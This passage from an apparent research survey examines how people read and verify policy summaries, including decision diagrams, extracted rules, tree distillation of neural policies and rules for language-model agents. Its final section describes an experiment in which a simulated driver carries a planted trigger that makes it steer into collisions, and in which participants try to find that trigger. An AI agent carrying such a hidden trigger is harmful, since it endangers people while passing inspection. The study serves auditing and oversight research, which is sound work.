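However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of notation, because the paired formulas weren't equivalent. Luo and Liu found exact equivalence hard to achieve, so they used pairs that largely captured the same task. In one published pair, the flat formula enforces the order with a series of "until" conditions, one of which appears twice, while the layered formula has no "until". Some of the improvement may therefore come from having less to read, or from avoiding an operator that people often misunderstand.

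The task was also easier than approving a specification. Participants chose among four descriptions, which they could do by looking for features that differed, such as which item came first. They did not have to decide whether any permitted trajectory would end badly. The study is good evidence that notation can affect how well people understand a formula, but it does not show whether layers would help an inspector find a loophole.

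### One case against every trajectory

In the 2019 experiment, people answered 92.6% of the questions correctly, about twice the score in the capture-the-flag experiment. The gap may be due to the difference between judging one state and judging every permitted trajectory. The table compares these results with related ones.

| Study | What people judged | Correct by guessing | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
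| Booth and colleagues, 2019 | One state | 50% | 92.6% |
| Righetti and colleagues, 2022 (DNFs) | One state | 50% | 91% |
| Righetti and colleagues, 2022 (DNFs) | A property of all states | 50% | 87% |
| Greenman and colleagues, follow-up | One trajectory | 50% | 73–98% |
| Siu and colleagues, 2023 | All permitted trajectories | 33% | 45% |
| Hurley and colleagues, 2024 | All permitted trajectories | 50% | 65% |

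The two rows for Righetti and colleagues best show how the question itself affects scores, because the same people answered questions about one case and about all cases. They scored only four percentage points lower on the questions about all cases. The rules were short formulas about a few letters, so a reader could find the answer by looking through a handful of terms. Having to consider all cases therefore doesn't by itself explain scores as low as 45% or 65%. It probably becomes a serious problem when there are too many cases to list and the text gives no quicker way to check them, as with the trajectories of a robot on a map.

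Several other differences could have lowered the scores in the STL experiments. Participants had to learn the rules of a game and a new set of operators in one sitting, and then work out how a robot could move around obstacles or opponents. Participants in the 2019 study read plain English about a situation in front of them, came from a different group, and reported some familiarity with logic. The number of possible answers also affects the scores, but a large gap remains after correcting for guessing.

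A cleaner experiment would give the same people the same specification and map, and ask whether one drawn trajectory satisfies the specification and whether every trajectory that satisfies it wins. If people did well on the first question and badly on the second, the cause would have to be the search through trajectories, not the operators. The experimenters could then add a losing trajectory for people to evaluate. Those who had approved the specification would only have to recognise that it permits this trajectory, and the follow-up data suggest that people with some training in temporal logic would usually get this right.

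## Decision diagrams for controllers and the merging of repeated parts

Engineers often use the term "controller" for a policy that chooses each action from the current state alone. Readers of such a policy don't have to think through trajectories, but a controller written as a decision tree can still have thousands of tests. Large trees tend to contain the same part many times, and a decision diagram shows each repeated part only once. This makes the summary shorter, but not necessarily easier to check.

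### From a tree to a diagram

Suppose a computer has learned the following tree for a new highway driver, with the five predicates and five actions from the 2019 experiment:

- Car in front?
  - No: exit next?
    - No: speed up
    - Yes: car to the right?
      - No: merge right
      - Yes: car behind?
        - No: slow down
        - Yes: do nothing
  - Yes: car to the left?
    - No: merge left
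    - Yes: car behind?
      - No: car to the right?
        - No: merge right
        - Yes: slow down
      - Yes: car to the right?
        - No: merge right
        - Yes: do nothing

The tree has eight tests. The driver follows the same advice before an exit and when it is stuck behind another car: merge right if there is room, and otherwise slow down unless there is a car behind. But the two copies of this advice look different because the tests for the right lane and the car behind come in different orders.

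To turn the tree into a diagram, we first put the questions in the same order on every path: front, exit, left, right, behind. The simplest way is to ask all five questions on every path, which gives a tree with 31 tests and 32 end points, one for each state.

Then we remove every test whose two answers lead to the same result. For example, if the road ahead is empty and the exit isn't next, the driver speeds up whatever the other answers are, so we drop the remaining three questions from that branch. This leaves seven of the 31 tests, and both copies of the advice now start with the test for the right lane, followed by the test for the car behind.

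Since the copies are now identical, we can keep one and connect both branches to it. The diagram has five tests:

| Test | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| Car in front? | go to "exit next?" | go to "car to the left?" |
| Exit next? | speed up | go to "car to the right?" |
| Car to the left? | merge left | go to "car to the right?" |
| Car to the right? | merge right | go to "car behind?" |
| Car behind? | slow down | do nothing |

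In practice, software removes and merges parts while it builds the diagram, so it never has to write out all 31 tests (Mues, Baesens and colleagues, *Decision Diagrams in Machine Learning*, 2004).

### Tests that people can read

The highway driver's predicates are yes-or-no statements, but most controllers work with numbers, which an ordinary binary diagram has to test bit by bit. A temperature from 0 to 31, for example, has bits worth 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. It is at most 18 if the 16 bit is off, or if the 8 and 4 bits are both off and at least one of the 2 and 1 bits is off too. The diagram needs five tests for this, and the reader has to convert the temperature to binary to use them.

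In *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams*, Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues make a similar point with the condition "at most 19". They count five bit tests for it, although three are enough. To avoid testing individual bits, they first learn a decision tree that reproduces the controller exactly, then build the diagram from the tree's predicates, such as "the temperature is at most 19". Software then swaps neighbouring tests to look for a better order.

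Reordering the tests can create paths that describe no state. In one of the paper's examples, a controller takes action b if x is at most 0, action a if x is above 2, and either action in between. A tree that first checks whether x is above 0 needs two tests. If the diagram has to check whether x is above 2 first, it needs three, because it then checks whether x is above 0 on both branches. On the branch where x is above 2, that check always succeeds, so the path for a failed check describes no state.

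To find such questions, the software follows each path from the top and keeps track of the answers so far. At each test, it uses a solver to check whether "yes" and "no" are both still possible. If only one is, it deletes the test and continues with the branch for that answer. In the example, this brings the diagram back to two tests.

A last step shortens the diagram further by allowing any action in states that the original controller doesn't cover.

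### How much merging saves

Chakraborty and colleagues tried their method on 25 controllers from standard collections. The table shows the number of tests after each step for five of them. A shared test is one that more than one branch leads to.

| Controller | Learned tree | Fixed order, merged | Better order | Impossible paths removed | Final diagram | Shared tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
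| triangle-tireworld.9 | 13 | 14 | 14 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| consensus.2 | 33 | 48 | 36 | 33 | 31 | 1 |
| cdrive.10 | 1,200 | 9,442 | 3,828 | 3,828 | 1,200 | 0 |
| exploding-blocksworld.5 | 2,490 | 14,857 | 6,648 | 6,504 | 3,635 | 1,346 |
| 10rooms | 8,648 | 1,332 | 419 | 344 | 344 | 211 |

Putting the tests in a fixed order usually adds more tests than merging removes, so most of the later steps are spent reversing that increase. The main exception is 10rooms, whose final diagram is 25 times smaller than its tree.

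Diagrams over bits are usually much larger than trees, and Chakraborty and colleagues report that their diagrams close 88% of this gap on average. They left out three controllers whose tree was larger than the diagram over bits and whose new diagram was smaller than the tree. Calculated from the sizes they print, 88% is the geometric mean over the other 22. Two of those also had trees larger than the diagram over bits, so there was no gap to close. Without them, the average is about 99%.

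They also write that their diagrams match or beat trees in half of the cases, but by their own figures they do so in 16 of 25, with 8 diagrams the same size as the tree and 8 smaller. The diagrams are on average 16% smaller than the trees, or about 4% smaller if 10rooms is excluded.

Merging made almost no difference to the controllers that a person might read in full. None of the 8 diagrams that matched their trees has a shared test, and no diagram with fewer than 60 tests has more than two. Tree-learning programs try to keep trees small, which leaves little repetition in the small ones. Chakraborty and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the number of processes in a computer protocol. The diagram had no shared parts with three to five processes, while more than 80% of its nodes were shared with 17, but by then it had 34,572 nodes, far too many for a person to read. Even 10rooms,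 with 344 tests, is much larger than the animal trees that Piltaver and colleagues gave their respondents, which had at most 11 leaves.

Merging seems to have helped more with small classifiers in the work on credit scoring. Mues, Baesens and colleagues worried that learned trees grow too large for the experts who have to validate them, partly because of repeated subtrees. They used two programs to extract rules from neural networks trained on three sets of loan data, which gave six sets of rules. They converted each set into a diagram and tried different orders of the tests to find the smallest one. The diagrams had 7 to 16 tests, and the trees in the same order had 7 to 51. Merging removed none of the tests in one case and between 33% and 69% of them in the other five.

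These savings are larger partly because Mues and colleagues chose the order of tests that suited the diagram and then made the tree follow it. For one set of rules from German loan data, this gives a diagram with 7 tests and a tree with 14. But in a related paper on decision tables, they give a tree that uses a different order and has only 8 tests for what appear to be the same rules. Compared with that tree, the diagram saves one test instead of seven. They acknowledge that the advantage might also be smaller against trees that can use a different order in each branch.

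Most of the reduction in size came before any merging. For the largest data set, a standard program learned a tree with 578 nodes. The rules extracted from the neural network were slightly more accurate. Written as a tree, they needed only 28 tests, and merging cut that to 11.

One of their diagrams shows why an expert might welcome merging. Its rules, which come from a bank in the Benelux countries, treat short-term cash loans and loans for second-hand cars alike if the applicant has little savings and doesn't work in one particular sector. Among these applicants, the rules accept anyone who has been a customer for more than three years or owns property. Of the rest, they refuse those who earn more than €719 and accept those who earn less. This income test looks backwards, and a credit expert would surely want to ask about it. It appears twice in the tree but only once in the diagram.

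### Is a smaller diagram easier to understand?

Neither group tested its diagrams on people. Mues and colleagues judged theirs concise enough "to be easily understood and applied", but they admit they had assumed that a compact diagram is better than a larger tree. They proposed an experiment to compare how quickly and accurately credit experts classify applicants with each. More than twenty years later, nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

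Chakraborty and colleagues measured the size of their diagrams and how long they took to build. They link size to understanding by appealing to Occam's razor, which they take to mean that the smallest explanation is the best. But Occam's razor is normally used to choose between explanations when we don't know which is true. A tree and the diagram we get by merging its parts describe the same controller, so they are equally true, and we can't use the principle to predict which one people will read more accurately.

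They also compare merging to avoiding duplicate code, and expect merging to make a controller psychologically less complex. Programmers avoid duplicates partly because someone who corrects one copy may forget the others. That is a good reason to merge if a person has to maintain the controller, but an inspector doesn't edit anything. Programmers also name shared code, whereas a merged part of a diagram has no name. However, names slowed readers down in the experiments with rules for aliens.

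There is little reason to expect merging to help a reader check a single case. Piltaver and colleagues found that the depth of the path mattered more than the number of leaves when people classified an animal. Merging identical parts doesn't change the length of any path. For example, when the road ahead is empty, the exit is next, and there are cars to the right and behind, the reader goes through four tests in both the seven-test tree and the diagram.

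Chakraborty and colleagues show how readable their diagrams are with triangle-tireworld, an example that doesn't depend on merging. In it, a car that may get a flat tyre has to reach its destination. They sum up the controller in two instructions: pick up the spare tyre at locations 3, 4 and 5, and follow a certain route. The diagram has 13 tests, compared with 38 for a diagram over bits, because its predicates are better. None of the 13 tests is shared, and the learned tree also has 13.

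Chakraborty and colleagues left out complemented edges because they make diagrams "much more difficult to comprehend". Many programs use these edges, which are arrows that reverse every answer below them, to make diagrams smaller by letting one part stand for both a rule and its opposite. They would shrink the diagram for the ten-switch hallway light from 19 tests to 10, but a reader would have to remember whether the number of reversals so far is odd or even. The judgement that they make diagrams harder to understand is also untested, but it fits the complaints about "none of" in the 2019 experiment. It seems to conflict with the idea that the smallest explanation is the best.

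*Template Decision Diagrams for Meta Control and Explainability* (Dubslaff, Klös and Päßler, 2024) takes reuse further with templates, which are patterns of decisions with blanks, much like procedures in a program. Merging can't join "if the left lane is free, merge left" to "if the right lane is free, merge right", because they test different predicates, but one template with the side left blank could cover both. Templates made the trees for standard controllers more than ten times smaller. Dubslaff and colleagues present this reduction as an improvement in explainability, but their abstract mentions a case study with underwater robots and no test on people.

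More recent work has returned to trees. In *dtControl 2+ε*, Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026) point out that comprehensibility depends on how complex the predicates are as well as on size. The paper describes the predicate diagrams, which Křetínský also worked on, as only partially closing the gap to trees. Kinská and colleagues shrink trees by leaving out decisions that hardly affect the outcome, which reduces one robot's tree from 33 nodes to 5 but, unlike merging, can change what the controller does.

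### One copy, several routes

The five-test driver shows how merging repeated parts could help a reader check a property. Suppose an inspector asks whether the car ever merges right into an occupied lane. The diagram tests the right lane only once, and the car merges right only if that lane is unoccupied. The seven-test tree has two such tests to check. If the answers were swapped in both copies, the inspector would find the same fault twice in the tree but only once in the diagram.

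If only one copy had the fault, the diagram would contain two separate tests of the right lane. The inspector could tell from this alone that the driver behaves differently in the two situations, because the software merges all identical parts. In a large tree, the inspector would have to compare the copies to notice this.

Merging is most helpful if every route to the shared part means much the same to the reader. *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams* (Jimenez-Roa, Heskes and Stoelinga, 2021) gives the example of a container whose seal can fail in two ways. Either a contamination tape fails together with a basic cause, or a metal seal, a plug and at least two of three compression seals all fail. If we test the parts in that order, the tree has 16 tests and the diagram has 8. The reader reaches the metal seal either because the tape held or because it failed without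 the basic cause. Both routes rule out the first kind of failure, so the reader can forget about the tape.

The routes in the driver's diagram have less in common. Suppose someone asks when the driver does nothing. In the seven-test tree, two end points say "do nothing", and the path to each gives one conjunction:

- ¬F ∧ E ∧ R ∧ B
- F ∧ L ∧ R ∧ B

where B means "there is a car behind me". In the diagram, there is only one such end point. The reader has to trace it back through the tests for the car behind and the right lane, and then follow both arrows that lead there. Someone who follows only one of them will get a conjunction that is correct but incomplete. A reader of the tree can also overlook an end point, but each one they find comes with its own complete path.

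Merging therefore reduces the number of tests but not the number of routes. The diagram for the hallway light has 19 tests and 1,024 routes, and 512 of those routes end with the light on, which is too many for a reader to list. Checking a property doesn't require such a list, because an inspector who crosses out the excluded answers has to look at each test only once, however many routes pass through it. Diagrams should therefore be better for checking whether a controller ever does something than for finding every situation in which it does, though this prediction is based on the structure of diagrams, not on experiments with readers.

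A merged part could do the most harm during validation. If the exit is next, the road ahead is empty and there are cars to the right and behind, the driver can reasonably do nothing, even if it misses the exit. But the driver also does nothing when there are cars on all four sides, so it may run into the one in front. An owner who reads the shared part with the exit in mind may approve it without thinking of the other case that leads to it. In the tree, the same advice appears again under "car in front" and "car to the left", which gives the owner a second chance to notice the problem.

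Suppose the owner does notice and has the driver slow down whenever it is boxed in. On that route, it no longer matters whether there is a car behind, so the two copies differ and can't be merged. The tree shrinks from seven tests to six, while the diagram grows from five to six. The original diagram was smaller only because the driver acted the same way in two situations that called for different actions.

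## How rules are extracted from a learned agent and what shortening them hides

Rewriting the highway driver's rules changes the driver only if the rules are its policy. If the policy is a neural network, someone has to extract rules from it, usually by recording what it does. These rules can misdescribe the network, partly because people try to keep them short.

### From recorded behaviour to a sentence

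Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, developed the method behind the DNFs in the 2019 experiment. It lets a robot answer questions from co-workers, such as "When do you merge left?", and they applied it to hand-written controllers as well as to policies from reinforcement learning. It has five steps:

1. A programmer defines the predicates. Each one pairs an English phrase, such as "a vehicle is in front of me", with a test that a computer can run on the raw state.
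2. The robot runs as usual while software records each state and the robot's action.
3. The software collects the states in which the robot merged left and works out which predicates were true in each. Thousands of states may shrink to a handful of descriptions.
4. A minimiser looks for a short DNF that holds for all of these descriptions and for none that came with a different action.
5. The software replaces the literals with their phrases and joins them with "and" and "or".

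Suppose the driver merged left with a car only in front, with a car only to the right, and with cars in both places, always with the left lane free. Written out in full, that is

(¬L ∧ F ∧ ¬R) ∨ (¬L ∧ ¬F ∧ R) ∨ (¬L ∧ F ∧ R)

The Quine–McCluskey method is the standard way to shorten such a list. It combines terms that differ in a single literal, then picks the fewest terms that cover every case. Here, ¬L ∧ F ∧ ¬R and ¬L ∧ F ∧ R combine into ¬L ∧ F, while ¬L ∧ F ∧ R and ¬L ∧ ¬F ∧ R combine into ¬L ∧ R. This reduces the nine literals to four and gives the DNF of the merging rule.

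### Trees that imitate networks

Another approach, distillation, trains a readable model (the student) to imitate the network (the teacher). Of the imitations Saulières lists, 17 are decision trees, 5 are programs and only 2 are sets of rules.

The simplest kind of distillation records the teacher's states and actions and fits a tree to them. But when the tree controls the agent, one mistake can lead to a state the teacher never reached, for which the tree has no example. An algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation) therefore lets the tree act, labels every state it reaches with the action the teacher would have taken, adds these examples to the data and fits a new tree. Kohler and colleagues found that this worked better than only recording the teacher, both on simple control tasks and on simulated robots.

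DAgger treats all states as equally important. On an empty road, however, almost any action will do, while beside another car the wrong one causes a crash. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced an algorithm called VIPER, which gives each state s the weight

V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the teacher's expected total reward if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy, and V(s) is its expected total reward if it follows its policy from s onwards. The weight is therefore the expected reward the teacher would lose by taking the worst action in that state. VIPER samples states in proportion to their weights, fits a tree, repeats this for several rounds and keeps the best tree.

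VIPER's trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes, about a tenth as many as DAgger's, and earned perfect scores in three tasks, including two versions of the video game Pong. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees still didn't offer the best trade-off between size and performance.

Bastani and colleagues wanted their trees to be verifiable by a computer rather than readable by people. In the simpler version of Pong, their tree had a perfect score, but a solver still found a starting position from which it would lose. They fixed this by making the paddle slightly longer. Their proofs are about the tree, so the guarantees apply only when the tree is used instead of the network.

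More recently, Kohler and colleagues distilled about 40,000 policies, including trees with 4 to 128 nodes and very small neural networks. Trees tended to do best on Atari games and small networks on simple control tasks. A small tree could solve Pong, whose states consist of 20 numbers, but none of the distilled policies solved Seaquest, whose states consist of 180.

*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) starts with trees of up to 1,024 leaves and then cuts them down. The main method runs the policy, counts how often it visits each node and removes the least-visited ones. If the reward falls too far, it tries again with half as many nodes. The table shows some of the steps for a simulated moon lander. The network's reward on this task was about 262, and an average of 200 counts as solving it.

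| Leaves | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 ± 125.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 ± 149.8 |
| 116 | 137.9 ± 164.4 |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 |
| 29 | 185.3 ± 130.5 |

A tree with 32 leaves is short enough for a patient person to read in full, and this one still solves the task on average. But the rewards vary so much that its lead over the neighbouring trees may be due to chance.

The table also doesn't show whether the small tree behaves like the network, because Ringer and Tokic compare rewards, not actions. In a version of the lander task with fewer possible actions, the unpruned tree earned 233 and the network earned 149. They suggest that the network had overfitted and the tree generalised better. If so, the tree scores higher because it acts differently from the network, which makes it an unreliable description of the network.

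Removing the least-visited nodes is also risky when a danger is rare. Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that some rarely visited nodes are crucial, so they check the reward. But suppose a driver needs a particular node once in 10,000 steps on average. If these occasions are independent, there is a 61% chance that none occurs in a test of 5,000 steps, in which case removing the node would not lower the measured reward.

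### States nobody recorded

A minimiser must also handle descriptions that don't occur in the record. Suppose that the driver merged left only when the left lane was free and a car was in front, and that the record contains no state with a car to the left.

| Car to the left (L) | Car in front (F) | What the driver did |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | stayed in its lane |
| no | yes | merged left |
| yes | no | never recorded |
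| yes | yes | never recorded |

If the minimiser counts the last two rows as "doesn't merge", it returns ¬L ∧ F. But if it may fill them in however it likes, it will count the last row as "merges left", because ¬L ∧ F and L ∧ F combine into a shorter rule:

F

Under the short rule, the car merges left whenever there is a car in front. Both rules match every recorded state, so both have a measured fidelity of 100%. But the short rule omits the requirement that the left lane be free, so it implies that the car will merge into another car, which nobody has seen it do.

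The longer rule isn't safe to rely on either. An inspector who finds ¬L in its only term will conclude that the driver never merges into an occupied lane, but no observation supports that conclusion or its opposite. The long rule may therefore give false reassurance, whereas the short one may cause a false alarm. The rules differ because of a setting in the minimiser.

Engineers call descriptions whose answers a minimiser may choose freely "don't-cares". They are useful in circuit design, where some combinations of inputs can't occur. Huang (2014), in *Programing implementation of the Quine-McCluskey method for minimization of Boolean expression*, presents a program that supports don't-cares and criticises some earlier programs for not supporting them. With a learned agent, some descriptions missing from the record are also impossible, such as a signal that is both high and low. Others are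 just rare, and the record alone doesn't show which are which. With 20 predicates, a record of 10,000 steps covers less than 1% of the million or so possible descriptions, so the minimiser can choose the answers for the rest.

Other tools use the same freedom, including care-set reduction, the last step in *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams*. Tree-learning programs use it automatically. In the driver's record, L is always "no", so testing L can't improve the fit, and the learned tree tests only F. VIPER's weights don't prevent this, because they apply only to states in the data.

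Freely filled-in states can at least reveal themselves when several rules claim them. Suppose the record also shows the driver speeding up when both positions are empty and slowing down when both are occupied. Only one description is now missing, a car to the left and none in front. If the software minimises the rule for each action separately, it gets

- merge left: ¬L ∧ F
- speed up: ¬F
- slow down: L

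In the missing case, the driver is supposed to speed up and slow down at the same time. If each recorded description came with only one action, this clash can occur only in an unrecorded state. A single-hit table would expose the clash, but software that resolves clashes by ordering the rules would hide it.

A more direct solution is to mark the unrecorded states. A table can have "never recorded" as a third answer, and a sentence can include a note, as in "merges left when there is a car in front; the left lane was free in every recorded state." Another option is to print two rules. The cautious rule, ¬L ∧ F, treats every missing state as "doesn't merge", and the generous rule, L ∨ F, treats them all as "merges". An inspector should use the generous rule to confirm that the driver never merges under some condition, and the cautious rule to confirm that it always merges. A property that passes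 this test holds whatever the driver does in the missing states. Here, "never merges left when L" fails the test, so the recorded states don't show whether it is true.

Counts would help too. If the record contains 300 independent situations with a car to the left and the driver never merged, the true merge rate in such situations could still be about 1%, since a driver with that rate would not merge in any of the 300 about 5% of the time. All of these marks make the summary longer, and only an experiment could show whether readers use them. With a simulator, the best remedy is to put a car in the left lane and record what the driver does.

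### What 98% agreement leaves out

An extracted rule usually disagrees with the agent on some decisions, even for states like those in the record. If it matches 98% of decisions and the errors are independent, the probability that it matches all of 100 decisions is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. With 99% agreement the probability is 37%, and raising it to 95% would require about 99.95% agreement.

Farooq and Iqbal (2026) show in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* how large a decision tree may need to be to reach such agreement. They distilled networks that steer small teams of simulated drones, which exchange messages while searching for targets on a grid. The last column applies the same calculation to their results for teams of five.

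| Greatest depth of tree | Agreement per decision | Chance of matching 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.2% | 0.01% |
| 12 | 95.4% | 1% |
| 15 | 97.9% | 12% |
| 20 | 98.3% | 18% |

At depth 15, each drone's tree has about 1,800 tests, and at depth 20 about 4,200. Better predicates made a bigger difference than greater depth. A tree of depth 15 matched 78.2% of decisions with the raw observations alone, and 97.9% with added features such as the distance to the nearest target.

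The errors in this experiment weren't independent. Farooq and Iqbal found that 68% of them occurred when a drone had at least three others within communication range. This clustering makes a tree more likely to match a whole flight, but the flights it gets wrong tend to contain several errors.

They also found that only 7% of the errors occurred close to another drone, where a wrong move could cause a crash, and use this to explain why the tree gave a good estimate of the collision rate. But that explanation depends on how often drones are close together, which they don't report. If drones are close together in 20% of states, the tree is wrong in under 1% of those states, but if they are close together in only 1% of states, it is wrong in about 15% of them.

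High agreement also doesn't put a useful limit on the danger. Suppose a computer has verified that the tree leads to a collision with probability p. If the tree disagrees with the network in a share ε of decisions, then over H steps the network's probability of a collision is at most p + Hε. For the drones, that is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2, which is useless as a limit because a probability can't exceed 1. Farooq and Iqbal therefore simulated the networks themselves for 10,000 episodes and found a collision rate of 0.2%, compared with 0.3% for the trees. That is reassuring, but the evidence comes from the simulation rather than the trees. For teams of seven, they put one source of error at up to 1.68 percentage points and write that this keeps the collision rate well below their 1% limit, which can't be right because the error alone exceeds the limit.

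Agreement with the teacher can favour the worse of two policies. Bastani and colleagues prove this with an invented task of T steps, in which the teacher earns a reward of T. One student disagrees with the teacher at only about one step, but that step is decisive, and the student earns nothing. The other disagrees at a fixed share of the steps but reaches a different goal worth almost as much. The first student has higher fidelity, so someone choosing a summary by fidelity alone would pick the one that leaves out the decisive step.

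Even a perfect reader can't find a fault that lies in the 2% of decisions the summary gets wrong. For auditors, Farooq and Iqbal suggest extracting parts of the tree, each with 8 to 15 nodes, that lead to likely collisions. People can read parts of this size, but any danger missing from the tree will also be missing from the extract.

### Time and bytes in place of readers

Testing summaries on people is expensive, so many researchers measure something a computer can calculate. Kohler and colleagues use the time a computer needs to choose an action to estimate how hard it is for a person to work out one case, and the policy's size in bytes to estimate how hard it is to read the whole policy. They first "unfold" each policy into plain Python code without loops or array operations. Before unfolding, policies of the same type got almost identical scores even when one was much larger.

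The two measures rank policies differently. Trees run faster than networks because a computer follows only one path through a tree, but a network can take up fewer bytes than a tree with a similar number of parameters. This supports the distinction between working out one case and reading a whole policy. Kohler and colleagues note that their results agree with earlier user studies, in which people understood trees more easily than equations. Networks that scored well also took less time to verify by computer, but Kohler and colleagues left trees out of that comparison because trees need different verification software.

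These measures are useful for sorting 40,000 policies, too many for any group of participants to read. But they don't capture many things that affected people in experiments. For a computer, multiplying by 30.830 is about as easy as comparing two numbers, and "none of" is not particularly hard. Replacing "a vehicle is to my left" with "x1" saves bytes, although people rate trees with meaningful names as easier. Aligned columns take up more space than lines of text, yet people search them faster.

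A minimiser also scores better on these measures if it drops the driver's safety condition, because F takes fewer bytes and less time to evaluate than ¬L ∧ F. Ringer and Tokic count leaves instead, which has the same drawback, since removing a test of L removes a leaf. They call for user studies to find out which measures reflect human understanding.

In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) extract logical rules from the responses of single neurons and measure the rules' size and number of "cognitive chunks". These measures resemble the features that Lage and colleagues varied in their experiments with alien medicines, so they relate more closely to human readers than size in bytes does. But those experiments tested only single cases, so a low count is not evidence that a reader would notice a missing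 condition, which experiments on fault-finding do test.

### Rules for language-model agents

Language models can now do the last step of Hayes and Shah's method, turning the rule into English. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) distil a policy into a decision tree, then have a language model explain the agent's action using the path that the current state follows through the tree. In a simulated rescue mission, people predicted the agent's next action about as well with these explanations as with a human expert's.

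But an explanation in free prose can contain more than the path does. For example, the explanations named a goal for the agent, which the path doesn't state. An expert checked these goals and found them right in 25% to 100% of the 20 samples, depending on the situation. Zhang and colleagues also observed that laypeople struggle to recognise invented facts. A template that only joins the programmer's phrases sounds clumsier but can't add anything.

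Language models also write rules for other agents to follow. Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Policy*, recorded two experts at a logistics company who review appeals about liability for damaged parcels. A language model turned the records into rules, which numbered 62 after eight rounds of corrections. The researchers then tested two forms of the rules on the same set of about 1,000 cases.

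| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Rules as instructions to a language model | 69.8% |
| Approving every appeal | 74.6% |
| Rules as a Python program | 79.6% |

The two forms scored differently, so they can't have been equivalent in practice. Zha and colleagues warn that the gap doesn't isolate the effect of form, because engineers kept extending the program for 22 days. The program also doesn't always score higher. On another 139 cases it scored 74.1%, while a language model without the rules scored 82.7%.

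Some of the problems came from predicates that seemed clear. The rules referred to the liability code on the screen, but a reviewer might have changed that code earlier in the same review. A rule that didn't account for this lowered accuracy from 90% to 70% until the team corrected it. Another rule mistakenly treated "headquarters did something" as "headquarters accepted the request". Checking the "ands" and "ors" would not have revealed either mistake.

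The program also approves every appeal that its other rules leave undecided. This default works well because about three-quarters of appeals deserve approval. Accuracy fell by 1 to 4 percentage points when undecided cases went to a language model instead. But a person who overlooks the default will misjudge when the program approves an appeal, as with a decision table whose gaps the software has filled.

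*RIMRULE* (Gao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shortens rules for language models that use software tools. A model proposes if-then rules after it makes mistakes. A program translates them into a fixed vocabulary, then deletes a rule, or extends it from one tool to a whole category of tools, whenever the reduction in length outweighs the loss of corrections. On one benchmark, this cut 151 rules to 121 and raised accuracy from 54.8% to 56.6%. But extending a rule to a whole category can also apply it to tools on which nobody has tried it, much as the minimiser extended the merging rule to occupied lanes.

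Gao and colleagues use the fixed vocabulary only to shorten and look up rules. The model receives the rules in ordinary English, because applying them only as symbols is too brittle for messy requests. The model therefore has to determine whether each condition holds, and its answer for the same condition may vary from one moment to the next.

With such conditions, equivalent formulas may no longer behave alike. Suppose F now means "there is a car uncomfortably close in front", and that in a borderline case a language model answers "yes" half the time, independently whenever the question comes up. The left lane is free and there is a car to the right. With the CNF, ¬L ∧ (F ∨ R), the car always merges, because R is enough. The exclusive DNF mentions F twice:

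(¬L ∧ F) ∨ (¬L ∧ ¬F ∧ R)

If the model outputs "no" in the first term and "yes" in the second, both terms fail and the car stays in its lane. This happens 25% of the time, although the formulas are logically equivalent.

The solution is to have the model judge each predicate once, record the answers and let ordinary software apply the formula. Equivalent forms then give the same result again, and a person can check the judgements separately from the logic. But the owner and the model may still understand a predicate differently. An inspector can prove from the rule "refund the customer if they are upset and the parcel is very late" that the agent never refunds a customer who isn't upset. If the model counts anyone who writes in capital letters as upset, the proof is still valid, but the owner may be paying for refunds that the rule was meant to prevent.

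## Experiments in which people look for a fault

Someone who has to approve an agent needs to notice what is wrong with it. Most experiments with rules don't measure this, because participants only answer questions about what the rules mean. In a few studies, people had to find a fault or correct a mistake, but they mostly looked at videos, weights or charts instead of logical formulas, so the results are only indirect evidence about policy summaries.

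### Looking for a trigger

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) asked 13 graduate students, who had all taken at least one course in AI or machine learning, to work out what triggered a planted fault in a simulated highway driver. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen. From then on, a second policy steered it towards collisions.

Eight of the participants could query the driver. They chose conditions from menus, such as the car's lane at the start and end of a clip, and the software searched a library of recorded drives for clips that matched. The software turned each query into a temporal-logic formula over predicates that an expert had defined. The other five had a fixed selection of 40 clips, ranked by an existing method for finding important moments.

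In a first task with a different fault, participants chose the trigger from four options. All eight people who could make queries found it, six of them as soon as they queried the right option. Those with fixed clips couldn't test an option of their choosing and mostly relied on which option they had seen most often.

Everyone then watched two clips of the collision fault, guessed its trigger, and tested their guesses with their tool. The table shows how many people identified the exact trigger.

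| Tool | Among the first guesses | As the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Fixed clips | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The people with fixed clips did better at first but worse by the end. Three of the four who had guessed the exact trigger later replaced it with a more general one that was only partly right. One participant, who needed clips that could refute their guess, said, "Watching the same behavior again and again would not help my confidence".

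The trigger is a conjunction of "in lane 2" and "above another car". Clips of collisions can suggest it, but confirming that both conditions matter also requires clips in which only one holds. One participant who could use queries found the right answer by asking first for clips with both conditions, then for clips of the car above another one in any lane, and also testing whether lane 2 alone was enough. Users asked for a "not in lane 2" option, which the menus lacked and which would have made such tests easier.

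With 13 people, the result is only suggestive. If the tools were equally good, the group with queries would still finish at least this far ahead about a third of the time. The other group started better, and a lead at least that large would occur by chance only about 9% of the time, although both groups saw the same two clips. Amitai and colleagues suggest that fixed clips may encourage guesses based directly on examples, while queries may encourage broader guesses, such as ones about speed.

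### Visible weights and extra bathrooms

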